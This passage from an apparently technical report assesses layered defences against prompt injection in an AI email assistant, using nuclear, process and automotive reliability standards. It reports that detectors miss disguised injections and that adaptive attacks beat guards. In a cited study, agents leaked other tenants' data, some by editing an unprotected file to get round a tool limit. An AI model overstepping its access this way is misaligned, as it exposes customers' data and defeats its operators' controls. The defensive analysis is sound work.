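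The guard cuts successful attacks by a factor of about 25 when tested with the automated search, but hardly at all when tested with the model-written attacks. The second comparison probably understates the guard's effect, because each attack on a safeguard started from prompts already developed against the unprotected model and improved them further. Even so, an assessor who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the protection the guard provides.

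Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore want the attacker specified with every estimate of dependence, and they treat an estimate made with a weak attacker as an upper limit on how different the layers' failures are. Other researchers have also defeated a set of safeguards by attacking the pipeline one stage at a time. The experiments cover small models and jailbreaks, so the figures may not apply to prompt injection.

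### A filter and the model behind it

An experiment from June 2026 comes closer to the first two layers of the invented assistant. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested released prompt-injection detectors on 210 attacks hidden in emails and tables. Biswas also gave every attack, including those a detector would have blocked, to two small Qwen models with no other protection. This shows whether the attacks that pass a detector are unusually likely to work on the model behind it.

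| Detector | Model | Success rate of missed attacks | Success rate of caught attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Larger Qwen | 38% | 46% |
| ProtectAI | Smaller Qwen | 43% | 43% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Larger Qwen | 44% | 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | Smaller Qwen | 41% | 45% |

Attacks that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. Biswas presents this as a weakness, since the detectors are no better at stopping attacks that work than attacks that would have failed anyway. But it helps in calculating a joint miss rate, because it suggests that the covariance is close to zero. ProtectAI missed 68% of the attacks and the larger Qwen model obeyed 41%. Multiplying these rates gives a prediction that 28% would beat both, and the actual figure was 26%.

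In the earlier example with plain and disguised attacks, the model obeyed 46% of the attacks that the filter missed and about 8% of those it caught. A difference that large would have been obvious in Biswas's data, but a moderate one might not have been. For ProtectAI and the larger Qwen model, the 95% interval for the share of attacks the model obeyed is 31% to 46% for missed attacks and 34% to 58% for caught ones. A smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 caught only 11 of the 210 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

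The result also comes from weak layers and fixed attacks. These two detectors missed more than half of the attacks, and the Qwen models had no instructions to resist injections. A model trained to ignore obvious injections might fail mainly on disguised ones, as the filter does, which would make the covariance positive.

### Why strong layers are hardest to study

To support a claim about the company's stack, a study would need to record each layer's decision on every attack, including attacks that an earlier layer would normally have blocked. It would also need to record the result with no layers, the version of each component, and what happened after any referral to a person. Repeated runs would show how much of the agreement between layers comes from the attack itself. Because the layers can affect each other, someone would still have to attack the assembled stack.

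Even a study that records all of this needs to observe joint failures, and strong layers produce very few. If two layers fail independently and each misses 10% of attacks, 1,000 attacks will produce about ten joint misses. If each misses 1%, it takes about 100,000 attacks to produce ten joint misses, and at 0.1% it takes ten million.

Testing the second layer only on attacks that the first has missed requires fewer tests. The invented filter missed 50 of its 1,000 benchmark attacks, so the company could give those 50 to the model. If the layers fail independently, the model should obey about 5 of them. If it obeyed 23, the 95% interval for its miss rate on these attacks would run from about 32% to 61%, which excludes its usual 10%. But if the filter had missed only 2 attacks, the company would have only two emails to test, and the results would be weak evidence about whether the layers fail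 independently.

A strong layer can also look more independent than it is because it rarely fails. In the experiments on Vicuna, the guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.014 and 0.110, far below those of any other pair. The guard blocked nearly everything, so its results hardly varied and had little chance to correlate with anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore do not take the low correlations as evidence that it fails on different requests. On Llama 2, where the guard let through only 1% of attacks, the correlations between repeated attacks on the guard alone were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704.

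Alotaibi and Ahmed leave open how to measure dependence between strong safeguards. A researcher could make a strong filter miss more attacks by raising its threshold for blocking. But the filter catches those extra attacks at its normal setting, and the model might handle them quite differently from the few that normally get through.

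## What changes if another layer can be argued to be free of faults?

Every layer considered so far fails on some share of attacks, so an assessor has to know how its failures overlap with those of the others. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to avoid this when one layer is so simple that it may have no faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so the requirement was a pfd no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might believe, without being certain, that its design has no faults.

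### The probability that a layer is not perfect

Littlewood and Rushby call the complex layer channel A and the simple one channel B. B is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however many demands it receives. They avoid the word "correct" because a program can be correct according to a specification that is itself wrong.

An assessor describes A by its pfd, pA, and B by the probability that it is not perfect, pB. A layer with a pfd of 1 in 100 fails on about one demand in every 100. If pB is 1 in 100, there is a 99% chance that B has no faults and will never fail, and a 1% chance that it contains a fault, which could cause failures rarely or often.

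Suppose that either channel can prevent the harm by itself and that we know both values. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is not perfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is not perfect) = pA × pB.

We can multiply the probability that A fails on the next demand by the probability that B has a fault because the two events are independent. B has the same fault whichever demand arrives, so learning that B is faulty doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next one. The product of two pfds, by contrast, needs a covariance term because some attacks are hard for both layers. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares the independent case to drawing balls from two urns, where neither draw affects the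 other. One urn holds all the demands that might arrive, and the other holds all the programs that B's developers might have produced.

### How uncertainty brings dependence back

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B too.

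Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers did or did not understand the requirements. If they did, pA and pB are both 1%. If they did not, pA is 9% and pB is 19%. The averages are 5% and 10%, whose product is 0.5%. But the average of the two possible products is higher, at 0.86%, because the high values occur together.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that beliefs about the two channels should be linked only through causes that the channels share, such as a common sensor or a misread requirement. They give these causes a probability C and assume that, if one exists, the system fails on every demand. The bound becomes

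C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB when there is no shared cause. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, PA is 1 in 1,000 and PB is 1 in 100. The product of PA and PB is also 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000, or 1 in 50,000.

Lowering both PA and PB to 1 in 10,000 would make their product 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000 because of C. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious value for PB because engineers had no experience of estimating such a probability.

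A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids C and needs only separate beliefs about each channel. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that pB is too can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million, because the two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to 15%. This result is a confidence level, though, and converting it to a single failure probability with Bishop and colleagues' worst-case rule would give about 15%.

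### Evidence that a layer is perfect

One failure in testing disproves perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then have the developers replace the whole channel. Supporting perfection through testing is much harder. Using conservative Bayesian inference, Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case even an endless run of successful tests leaves confidence in perfection unchanged, because a program with a tiny pfd would pass them too. Most of the support therefore has to come from the simplicity of the design and from formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification.

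Zhao and colleagues also propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", meaning that B's pfd is below some very small number ε. If pB is now the probability that B falls short of this, the bound is

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

A reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years needs an ε of about 1 in 10,000 for a 99% chance of no failures. For the 40,000 attacks on the invented email assistant, ε would have to be about 1 in 4 million. Even an ε that small would offer little protection against an attacker who finds the one email that works and keeps sending it, so a security rule needs to be closer to true perfection.

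### A fixed rule behind the email filter

The hypothetical assistant's gate misses 5% of harmful actions, so it isn't perfect. Suppose the company replaces the gate with a rule, enforced outside the model, that lets the assistant email only addresses within the company. The harm here is a file leaving the company by email. The filter and the model together are channel A, and the rule is channel B.

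The assessor puts the chance that the rule has a flaw at 2%, and the chance of a shared cause at 1 in 10,000. The filter and the model together let through 2.3% of the mixed plain and disguised attacks, so the bound is

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.023 × 0.02 = 0.00056, or about 1 in 1,800.

Without the filter, the model obeys 10% of attacks and the bound rises to about 1 in 480. The filter therefore cuts the bound by a factor of about 3.8.

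That factor applies only to the next attack. The rule either has a flaw or doesn't, and if it has one, an attacker can keep trying. Ignoring shared causes, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks succeeds is at most 1.8% with the filter and 2.0% without it. Both figures are close to the 2% chance that the rule is flawed. If the rule is perfect, no number of attempts will get a file out by email, an assurance that no detection rate can give.

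An attacker who has found a flaw in the rule will also choose emails likely to pass the filter. The assessor should then use the 22.6% miss rate for disguised attacks, which raises the bound to about 1 in 220.

### Permission limits in a real test

A fixed rule is not automatically a good candidate for channel B. Yang's 174 rules always produce the same result for the same action, but they missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. Aljumaily and colleagues compared four fixed-rule gates on 33 attack variants that would cause harm if run. A list of permitted tools let through 27. Adding simple checks on the details of each action reduced this to 18, and more careful checks reduced it to 6. The strictest gate, which ties permissions to the task, let through one.

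In the tests with real models, 2 attacks got past the strictest gate with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. All 14 belonged to the same one of the study's 13 tasks, in which the attacker wants a false statement in a pressure report that the agent is allowed to write. If the 156 attacks on each model were spread evenly over the tasks, each task had 12, so the attack on the report worked every time with the larger model. The gate's average miss rate of 7.7% with that model would then come entirely from one task in which it missed every attack.

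The near-perfect result on the other tasks comes partly from the study's design, because the permissions in the strictest gate match the rules used to score the attacks. A real company would have to write its own policy and would probably leave gaps. In the simulation where the attacker fully controls the model, average harm rose from 0.69 out of 10 with a complete policy to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 5.32 when the chance was 60%.

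### Tenant isolation and a writable file

Another kind of limit removes the dangerous choice from the model. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied a hotel-management service run by their own organisation. Its many customers, or tenants, share one database. In such a service, the agent usually specifies which tenant's data to use, and the service checks that the user's account has access. This check does not catch the mistake if the account covers several hotels and the agent specifies the wrong one.

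Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The account in each trial could see three hotels but was working on one. In some trials, the user gave a plausible business reason for fetching another hotel's figures:

| Protection | Trials | Trials that exposed another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| The agent names the hotel and the service checks the account | 41 | 26 |
| The same, with an instruction to the model not to fetch other hotels' data | 33 | 0 |
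| The tool has no way to name a hotel | 56 | 12 |

In the first row, agents tried to read another hotel's data in 26 trials, and the service allowed it every time. The zero in the second row is an estimate of how models behave, with a 95% interval that goes up to 10%, and it could change with the next model.

The 12 leaks in the last row bypassed the tool, which never accepted a request for another hotel. The test setup recorded which hotel was in force in an unprotected file, and the agents changed it using their general access to the test computer. The real service keeps this information in a cryptographically signed credential. The service refused all seven missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials that the team tried, but the team did not test the whole path with a valid one.

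Someone could have correctly argued that the tool could not name another hotel, and the data would still have leaked. A proof covers a model of the system, and the model would not have included this file. Baig and colleagues offer no machine-checked proof. They rely on four stated assumptions, including that administrators grant the right access and that all data leaves through the protected path. In the production version, code that bypasses this path can read every tenant's data.

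They also found ordinary configuration errors. Three entries in the hand-written list of database tables were wrong, and one caused the service to return deleted records. In one pair of linked tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record, so a rule that filtered only the main table would have exposed guests' details. An assessor who gives such a rule a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed needs evidence about the configuration as well as the code.

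### Untrusted data and tired reviewers

Some systems mark outside data as untrusted, or "tainted", and apply stricter rules to the agent's actions after reading it. Others separate planning from reading. Aljumaily and colleagues describe CaMeL, which works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone and checks each tool call against a policy. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Fixing the plan in advance can stop an email from adding a step, but a planned summary may still repeat a false figure from the email.

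Aljumaily and colleagues used tainting to decide when a person must approve an action. In their simulation of a fully controlled model behind the strictest gate, requiring approval reduced the share of episodes with an unauthorised action from 23.1% to 8.7%. Ordinary tasks generated an average of 0.57 approval requests each. When the taint tracking failed completely, average harm returned to 0.69, the same as with the gate alone, so the gate still limited the damage.

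The simulated reviewer initially catches 90% of bad actions, but catches fewer with fatigue and repeated requests. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6%, and at that rate the review could reduce 23.1% to about 20% at best. Without a gate, the simulated attacker got a severe action approved in every episode, or in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer never tired. A fixed limit of one approval request per episode reduced the share to 17.3%. The limit is deterministic but the reviewer's decision isn't, so an assessor should treat the reviewer as another channel A.

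### What a perfect rule still allows

Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 flight on which a monitor worked as designed and made an emergency worse. It treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

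They conclude that the match between a monitored property and the danger should be measured by a reliability figure, not by perfection, because the match is better on some demands than on others. The email rule also matches the danger unevenly. It blocks a legitimate reply to a customer but allows a reply that gives a colleague a fraudulent account number.

The rule offers no protection against the fraudulent reply, so pB is 1 and the bound is pA. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 attacks on the assistant aim at actions that the rule permits. With the usual mix of plain and disguised emails, 400 of these attacks succeed without the filter and 92 with it. If all 4,000 are disguised, 2,200 succeed without the filter and 902 with it.

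### Whether the filter is still needed

Deep and colleagues conclude from their tests that application code must enforce security boundaries. Their output filter was the only defence that had never leaked, and when they removed it from a stack of several defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. But the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale that gives 0.30 for each secret, so no complete secret got out. The remaining layers, which included an input filter, had prevented that together, although each had failed when tested alone. This was a single run, but it gives little support for discarding the other layers.

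Aljumaily and colleagues say filters and similar defences reduce the number of attempts that reach the gate. In their simulation, adding such defences to the strictest gate made no difference when the attacker fully controlled the model. That result follows from assuming that the model always obeys the attacker, so it can't show whether a filter would have kept the attacker from gaining control.

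One of their calculations about detectors also depends on an assumption. They had no measurement, so they supposed that a detector catches 60% of attacks, and found that an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 86.5% of the time. An earlier assumption, that the defence weakens with each attempt, had given 99.8%. They later tested a real detector, the agent's own model acting as a classifier, together with spotlighting:

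| Defence | Successful attacks, smaller model | Successful attacks, larger model | Ordinary tasks completed, smaller model | Ordinary tasks completed, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Strictest gate | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

The detector and spotlighting stopped the attacks on the pressure report that the gate had to allow, which is the best evidence here for keeping a filter behind good rules. With the smaller model, they also reduced completed tasks from 71% to 44%. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that an adaptive attacker would do better.

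Baig and colleagues also want both kinds of protection, but they identify requests whose legitimacy no detector can determine. A manager may have a good reason to ask for another hotel's figures, but the text of the request does not show whether the manager is entitled to them. The fraudulent reply is similarly hard to detect, because an email announcing new bank details can look exactly like a genuine one. The filter may therefore be worst at recognising the attacks it is most needed against, so the company should measure its miss rate on those attacks separately before giving it any credit for stopping them.

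## How do safety-critical industries give credit to one protective layer?

Measuring how often every pair of layers fails together would take too long in a chemical plant, and is nearly impossible for layers that rarely fail. Engineers in the process, nuclear and car industries therefore rely on rules about which layers may count towards a reliability claim and how much credit each may receive. The rules are crude, and some only make sense when the events that require a layer to act happen by accident.

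### From a risk target to a required pfd

Chemical companies mostly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk calculation that came into general use after a textbook appeared in 2001. Two of its originators review how companies apply it in a paper with a colleague, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. The analyst takes one scenario at a time, meaning one cause and one consequence, and decides how often the company can tolerate the consequence. The cause is called the initiating event. If it happens f times a year and three independent layers have pfds of p₁, p₂ and p₃, the consequence should happen

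f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

times a year. If that is more often than the company can tolerate, the shortfall determines the pfd that a new or better layer must achieve.

Consider a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, with possibly fatal results. Suppose the company tolerates one burst in 10,000 years, and the pump that drives the flow fails once in five years. (These figures are invented.) When the flow drops, the plant's control system turns the burners down to a minimum flame. An alarm also tells an operator to act. With a pfd of 0.1 for each of these layers, the expected frequency is

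0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 bursts a year, or one in 500 years.

This is 20 times the tolerable frequency, so a separate system that shuts off the fuel needs a pfd of 0.05 or lower. The company could also buy a pump that fails only once in 50 years, and the shutdown system would then need a pfd of only 0.5 or lower.

The same steps can be used to set a target for the email assistant's filter. Suppose 40,000 attacks arrive in a year and the company tolerates four successes, or 1 attack in 10,000. If the model and the gate together let 1 in 200 succeed, the filter may miss at most 2%. But if the model obeys 46% of the injections that pass the filter, as it did with the mixture of plain and disguised emails, the filter may miss only 0.43% (0.0001 / (0.46 × 0.05)). The company would also have to remeasure the 46% after improving the filter, because different attacks would then get through.

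### Which safeguards count

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) credits only independent protection layers. According to Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable. It is effective if it prevents the consequence whenever it works as designed, so a safeguard may count in one scenario and not in another. It is independent if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another credited layer affects it. It is auditable if someone can check periodically that it works, achieves its claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) and is properly maintained.

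If two safeguards share a cause of failure, only one may count, and Primatech suggests choosing the one with the higher pfd to be cautious. The invented filter and model are both weak against disguised requests, so an analyst following this advice would credit the model's 10% and the gate's 5%. The filter would get no credit, even though it reduced successful attacks from the mixture by a factor of 4.3. Bridges and colleagues recommend replacing LOPA in such cases with a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent shared causes explicitly.

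Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* warns that inexperienced teams often miss shared causes of failure, and so accept risks that are too high.

A layer's pfd must also include everything that could stop the layer from working, even parts that belong to another system. For example, a pressure relief valve often has a manual valve next to it that someone can close for maintenance and forget to reopen. In data that several companies shared, the relief valve's own pfd was between 0.001 and 0.02, but the chance of finding the manual valve closed was between 0.01 and 0.04, even when it was tagged to stay open. A later LOPA textbook therefore set the pfd of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a plant could justify a lower figure.

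An email filter's boundary would include any mailbox that the company exempts from scanning, any attachment the filter can't open, and any time limit after which mail is delivered unscanned. If 4% of attacks bypass scanning in these ways, a filter that misses 5% of the attacks it scans misses 8.8% of all attacks (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05).

People count as shared parts too. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to credit a work team only once in a scenario. Under that rule, an employee who sees the filter's warning and later approves the assistant's action would count as only one layer.

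### The ceiling on the ordinary control system

A plant's control system keeps the process running normally, and its makers do not have to build it to the standard of a safety system. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic safety systems, therefore limits the credit for a protective function in the control system to a risk reduction factor of ten, or a pfd no lower than 0.1. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a longtime member of a committee that works on the standard, explains the rule using a furnace like the one above.

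The standard also limits how many of the control system's protective functions can count in one scenario. The limit is two, or one if the control system itself starts the scenario. When the pump fails, the company can therefore credit both the minimum flame and the alarm, which also runs through the control system. If a fault in the control system cuts the flow, also once in five years, the company can credit only one of them. The expected frequency is then 0.02 bursts a year, and the shutdown system needs a pfd of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The minimum flame would be a poor choice for the remaining credit because it probably relies on the flow sensor that failed.

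Marszal defends the allowance of two with fault-tree calculations. If two functions share only the central processor and have separate sensors, circuit cards and valves, the pair can achieve a risk reduction of 100 but not 1,000. A backup controller does not make the processor independent, since it takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed.

An email assistant could use one language model to read a message, screen it for injections and judge the resulting action. The IEC rule would allow credit for at most two of these three uses. Even two would be generous, because the shared model makes the judgement that the attacker is trying to corrupt, while the furnace's processor is a small source of failure compared with its sensors and valves.

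### Integrity levels and design faults

The shutdown system falls under a more general standard, IEC 61508, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the levels together with the standard's figures for how many demands a program must have handled without failure to qualify:

| Level | Required pfd | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
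|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 460,000 |

The number of demands is enough to support the strictest pfd in each band. The shutdown system needs SIL 1 in the pump scenario and SIL 2 in the control-system scenario.

These bands apply only to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. For busier functions, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. A filter that receives ten attacks a day and misses 5% of them fails about once every two days. That is roughly 2,000 times too often for SIL 1, although a 5% miss rate would meet SIL 1 for a rarely used function.

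IEC 61508 treats two kinds of failure differently. Random hardware failures come from processes such as wear, and engineers can estimate their rate from records of many similar parts. Design faults, which the standard calls systematic, are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that duplicating hardware can greatly reduce the effect of random failures. A second copy of a program helps much less because, like a second copy of a filter, it has the same design faults as the first and fails under the same conditions.

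Engineers calculate whether the hardware's probability of failure on demand (pfd) falls within the required band. For design faults, the standard instead prescribes development and checking techniques, which become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A program developed to SIL 2 has been through the process required for that level, but this doesn't guarantee that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100.

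DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, warns that a program's failure rate cannot be inferred from the level to which it was developed. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly concluded that, for software in general, a better process can produce better software, but the correlation is too weak to serve as evidence that a particular program is dependable. Research for ONR also found that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

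Daniels and Tudor go further and distrust most statistical estimates for software. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. The example is a good argument against relying on a long record when conditions are about to change, but it doesn't refute Littlewood and Strigini's argument that failures can be uncertain even when their causes are fixed.

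An audit of how the supplier collected and labelled the filter's training data could support confidence in a test result, but it couldn't replace the test.

### The beta factor

Duplicated hardware can still fail together, for example if a technician miscalibrates both sensors. The beta factor, β, is the share of one component's failures that also disable its duplicate.

Suppose a shutdown system has two pressure sensors and works if either does. Each fails at a rate λ of 0.02 a year, and technicians test both at the same time, once a year (T = 1). A failed sensor stays unnoticed for half a year on average, so each has a pfd of λT/2, or 0.01. Multiplying gives 0.0001 for the pair. With β at 10%, the calculation becomes

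- failures from a shared cause: βλT/2 = 0.1 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.001
- separate failures that overlap: ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 = 0.018² / 3 = 0.00011
- total: about 0.0011, or 1 in 900.

The second sensor therefore reduces the pfd by a factor of nine, not 100. Shared causes account for about 90% of the remaining pfd, so better protection against separate failures would hardly reduce it.

The second term also shows the covariance effect from earlier. Its divisor is 3, rather than the 4 that squaring the average pfd would give, because both sensors are more likely to have failed late in the year, long after the last test. Testing them at different times reduces this overlap. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) provides formulas for groups of up to four components that allow for common causes, staggered tests and faults that a test does not find.

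Engineers often choose β with a checklist covering matters such as physical separation and differences in design, and 10% is towards the high end of the usual range for sensors. β can be much higher for two similar security layers. In Yang's test of layers that judge an agent's actions, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both. A simple version of the calculation for single decisions, βp + ((1 − β)p)², gives that 5.2% when β is about 46%. This estimate applies only to the actions in Yang's test. Unlike heat or dust, an attacker can raise β by looking for a weakness that both layers share.

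### Limits in nuclear guidance

ONR sets limits on claims for software-based systems, whatever the calculation says. The current issue of its guidance dates from December 2023 and is due for review in December 2026:

| System | Lowest pfd that ONR will normally accept |
|---|---|
| One computer-based system without a special justification | about 0.3 |
| All low-integrity computer-based systems in one accident sequence, taken together | about 0.1 |
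| One computer-based safety system with the strongest justification | 0.0001 |

The second limit applies to equipment such as control systems, which may have a minor safety role. ONR worries that several small credits could add up to a large one when nobody can tell how often the programs would fail together. The limit is stricter than IEC 61511, which allows two functions in one control system to claim a combined risk reduction of 100. An operator that wants more credit may have to justify each system as a full safety system.

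For that justification, the developer must show excellent practice from specification to final testing, and people independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. If the examination finds many faults, the operator must ensure they are corrected, review the development process for similar errors, and repeat enough of the independent checks. ONR also expects SIL 4 techniques for a claimed pfd of 0.0001, although IEC 61508 would put that value in the SIL 3 band.

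ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex software systems are independent enough to multiply their pfds. It therefore expects a second system built from simple hardware when a reactor needs a pfd below 0.0001 to prevent a large release of radioactive material. It will consider two different computer systems instead, but only case by case. At Sizewell B, the two shutdown systems together needed a pfd of 1 in 10 million, and the justification relied on the simplicity of the hard-wired one.

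*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) sets out the shared position of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries. It accepts numerical targets for software reliability but warns that they are "less demonstrable" than other requirements. The latest revision states that its positions also apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning.

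Without the invented filter, 200 of the 40,000 mixed attacks succeed. With the filter, ONR's default of 0.3 predicts 60 successes and the supplier's 5% predicts ten, while the true number is 46. If all the attacks are disguised, the default predicts 330 successes and the true number is 451. The default was meant for nuclear equipment, and its closeness to the true number for mixed attacks is partly luck, but even this very cautious figure gives the filter too much credit when the attacker chooses the emails.

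### Splitting a requirement between elements

Car makers follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which grades safety requirements from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers may split a requirement between two elements if each can meet it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. A level D requirement can become two level B requirements, or one at level C and one at level A. They must analyse how the two elements could fail together. Splitting the requirement does not change the target for random hardware failures of the whole function.

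Another permitted split leaves one element at level D and gives the other no safety level. The company with the email assistant could similarly assign the whole requirement to the fixed rule that blocks mail to outside addresses. The filter would still be useful but would receive no credit. This works only for harms that the rule can prevent.

Makers of car parts often design a component before they know which vehicle will contain it, and a filter supplier also has this kind of problem. The ISO 26262 term for such a component is a "safety element out of context". The developer writes down assumptions about the vehicle and the safety requirements, then develops the component to meet them. The car maker must later check that the assumptions are true of its vehicle. If one is false, somebody has to change the component or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

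The nuclear regulators treat general-purpose control platforms in much the same way. A platform's qualification must state its conditions of use. Each plant must compare those conditions in detail with its own and do further tests where they differ. After any change to the platform, an analysis must determine how much of the qualification to repeat.

Skipping the comparison can be disastrous. The National Research Council describes guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the operating environment no longer held, and the rocket was lost. Similarly, a filter supplier that tested only English emails at one threshold would have to state both conditions, and a customer with German mail would need more tests before using the result.

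### How analysts misuse the numbers

Bridges and colleagues say that companies often take a pfd from a published list without checking that their own equipment achieves it. A relief valve in clean gas, for example, is much more reliable than one in acid. Even a figure that was good at first is no longer valid if the plant neglects maintenance or the equipment does worse in the plant's own tests.

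They have also seen engineers count one safety system, with two sensors, one processor and two valves, as two layers. This lowers the calculated pfd because the analysis ignores the shared processor. Other analysts "cook" a result that misses its target by adding factors that may not apply, such as the chance that nobody is nearby. The originators expected companies to use LOPA on 1% to 5% of scenarios, but some now require it for all of them.

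The calculation is also imprecise. Bridges and colleagues consider each value in it typically uncertain by a factor of ten either way. The errors may not cancel, because the same managers and maintenance staff look after all the layers, and poor management can raise every pfd at once.

As a warning, they compare the one meltdown per million reactor-years that they say licensing studies predicted with their own count of five to eight in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is several hundred times the predicted rate. The count is rough, and they say three of the eight meltdowns were never published. They consider calculated risks below 1 in 10,000 a year meaningless, which puts the furnace's target at the limit. They also report overly pessimistic analyses, in which companies assumed the worst possible consequence and bought unnecessary safety systems. They advise distrusting the numbers themselves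 and trusting comparisons between ways of reducing the risk.

### Demands that an attacker chooses

Many of these rules would apply to a filter with little change. A bypass defeats a layer whether the demand is an accident or an attack, and an analyst can count a shared component twice in either case. The rules on auditing, stated conditions of use and limits on the total credit for weak layers would also apply.

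The frequency calculation is harder to transfer. A weak shutdown system does not make the pump in front of it fail more often, so the analyst can estimate f separately from the pfds. An attacker who finds a weak filter may send more emails and choose the kind that it misses, which changes both f and the filter's pfd. Crediting only one of two dependent layers does not solve this. For the invented stack, it gives an attack success rate of 1 in 200, but if every email is disguised, the true rate is 1 in 89, even with the filter in place.

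When demands are frequent, multiplying a layer's pfd by the demand rate can overstate the number of accidents. Bridges and colleagues consider a layer with a pfd of 0.01 that receives ten demands a year and is tested once a year. Multiplication gives 0.1 accidents a year, but they would instead use the rate at which the layer breaks, 0.02 a year. A stuck valve stays stuck until a demand or a test reveals it and someone repairs it, so extra demands add few accidents. But an email filter can miss a particular email without being broken, so extra attacks add to the number that succeed.

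Process safety takes sabotage into account. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, has proposed seven attributes of a protection layer. One is access security, which Primatech says includes protection against cyber attacks. But access security is meant to stop people from changing or disabling the layer, and the sender of a prompt injection can exploit a mistake the filter already makes without doing either.

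ONR's guidance on cyber security treats a security update as a software modification, so each update needs the review that any modification would. Because threats change too quickly for this process to fit easily, the guidance recommends security features that depend as little as possible on updates. A fixed rule about where the assistant may send files can meet that recommendation, but a filter that learns from past attacks needs regular retraining, and each new version needs new evidence for its miss rate.

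## What do security and AI certification schemes certify about such a component?

A filter supplier may show buyers a certificate as well as a detection rate. Before giving the filter any credit for the certificate, an assessor has to know what the certifier examined, what the certifier assumed about the filter's surroundings, and whether anyone set a limit on how often the filter fails. Security certificates usually cover the first two in detail and omit the third.

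### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO and IEC publish its criteria as ISO/IEC 15408. Evaluators call what they examine the target of evaluation. Under Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022), the target can be a whole product, part of a product or several products together, but nobody should present an evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

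The supplier states its claim in a security target, which lists the threats, the security requirements and the assumptions about the environment. According to *Developer intro to CC* (2024), by the evaluation laboratory atsec, it also specifies the configurations for which the result is valid. For the invented filter, the security target might specify the version and the threshold, and assume that all mail passes through the filter. If the company later raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, it would be running a configuration that nobody had evaluated.

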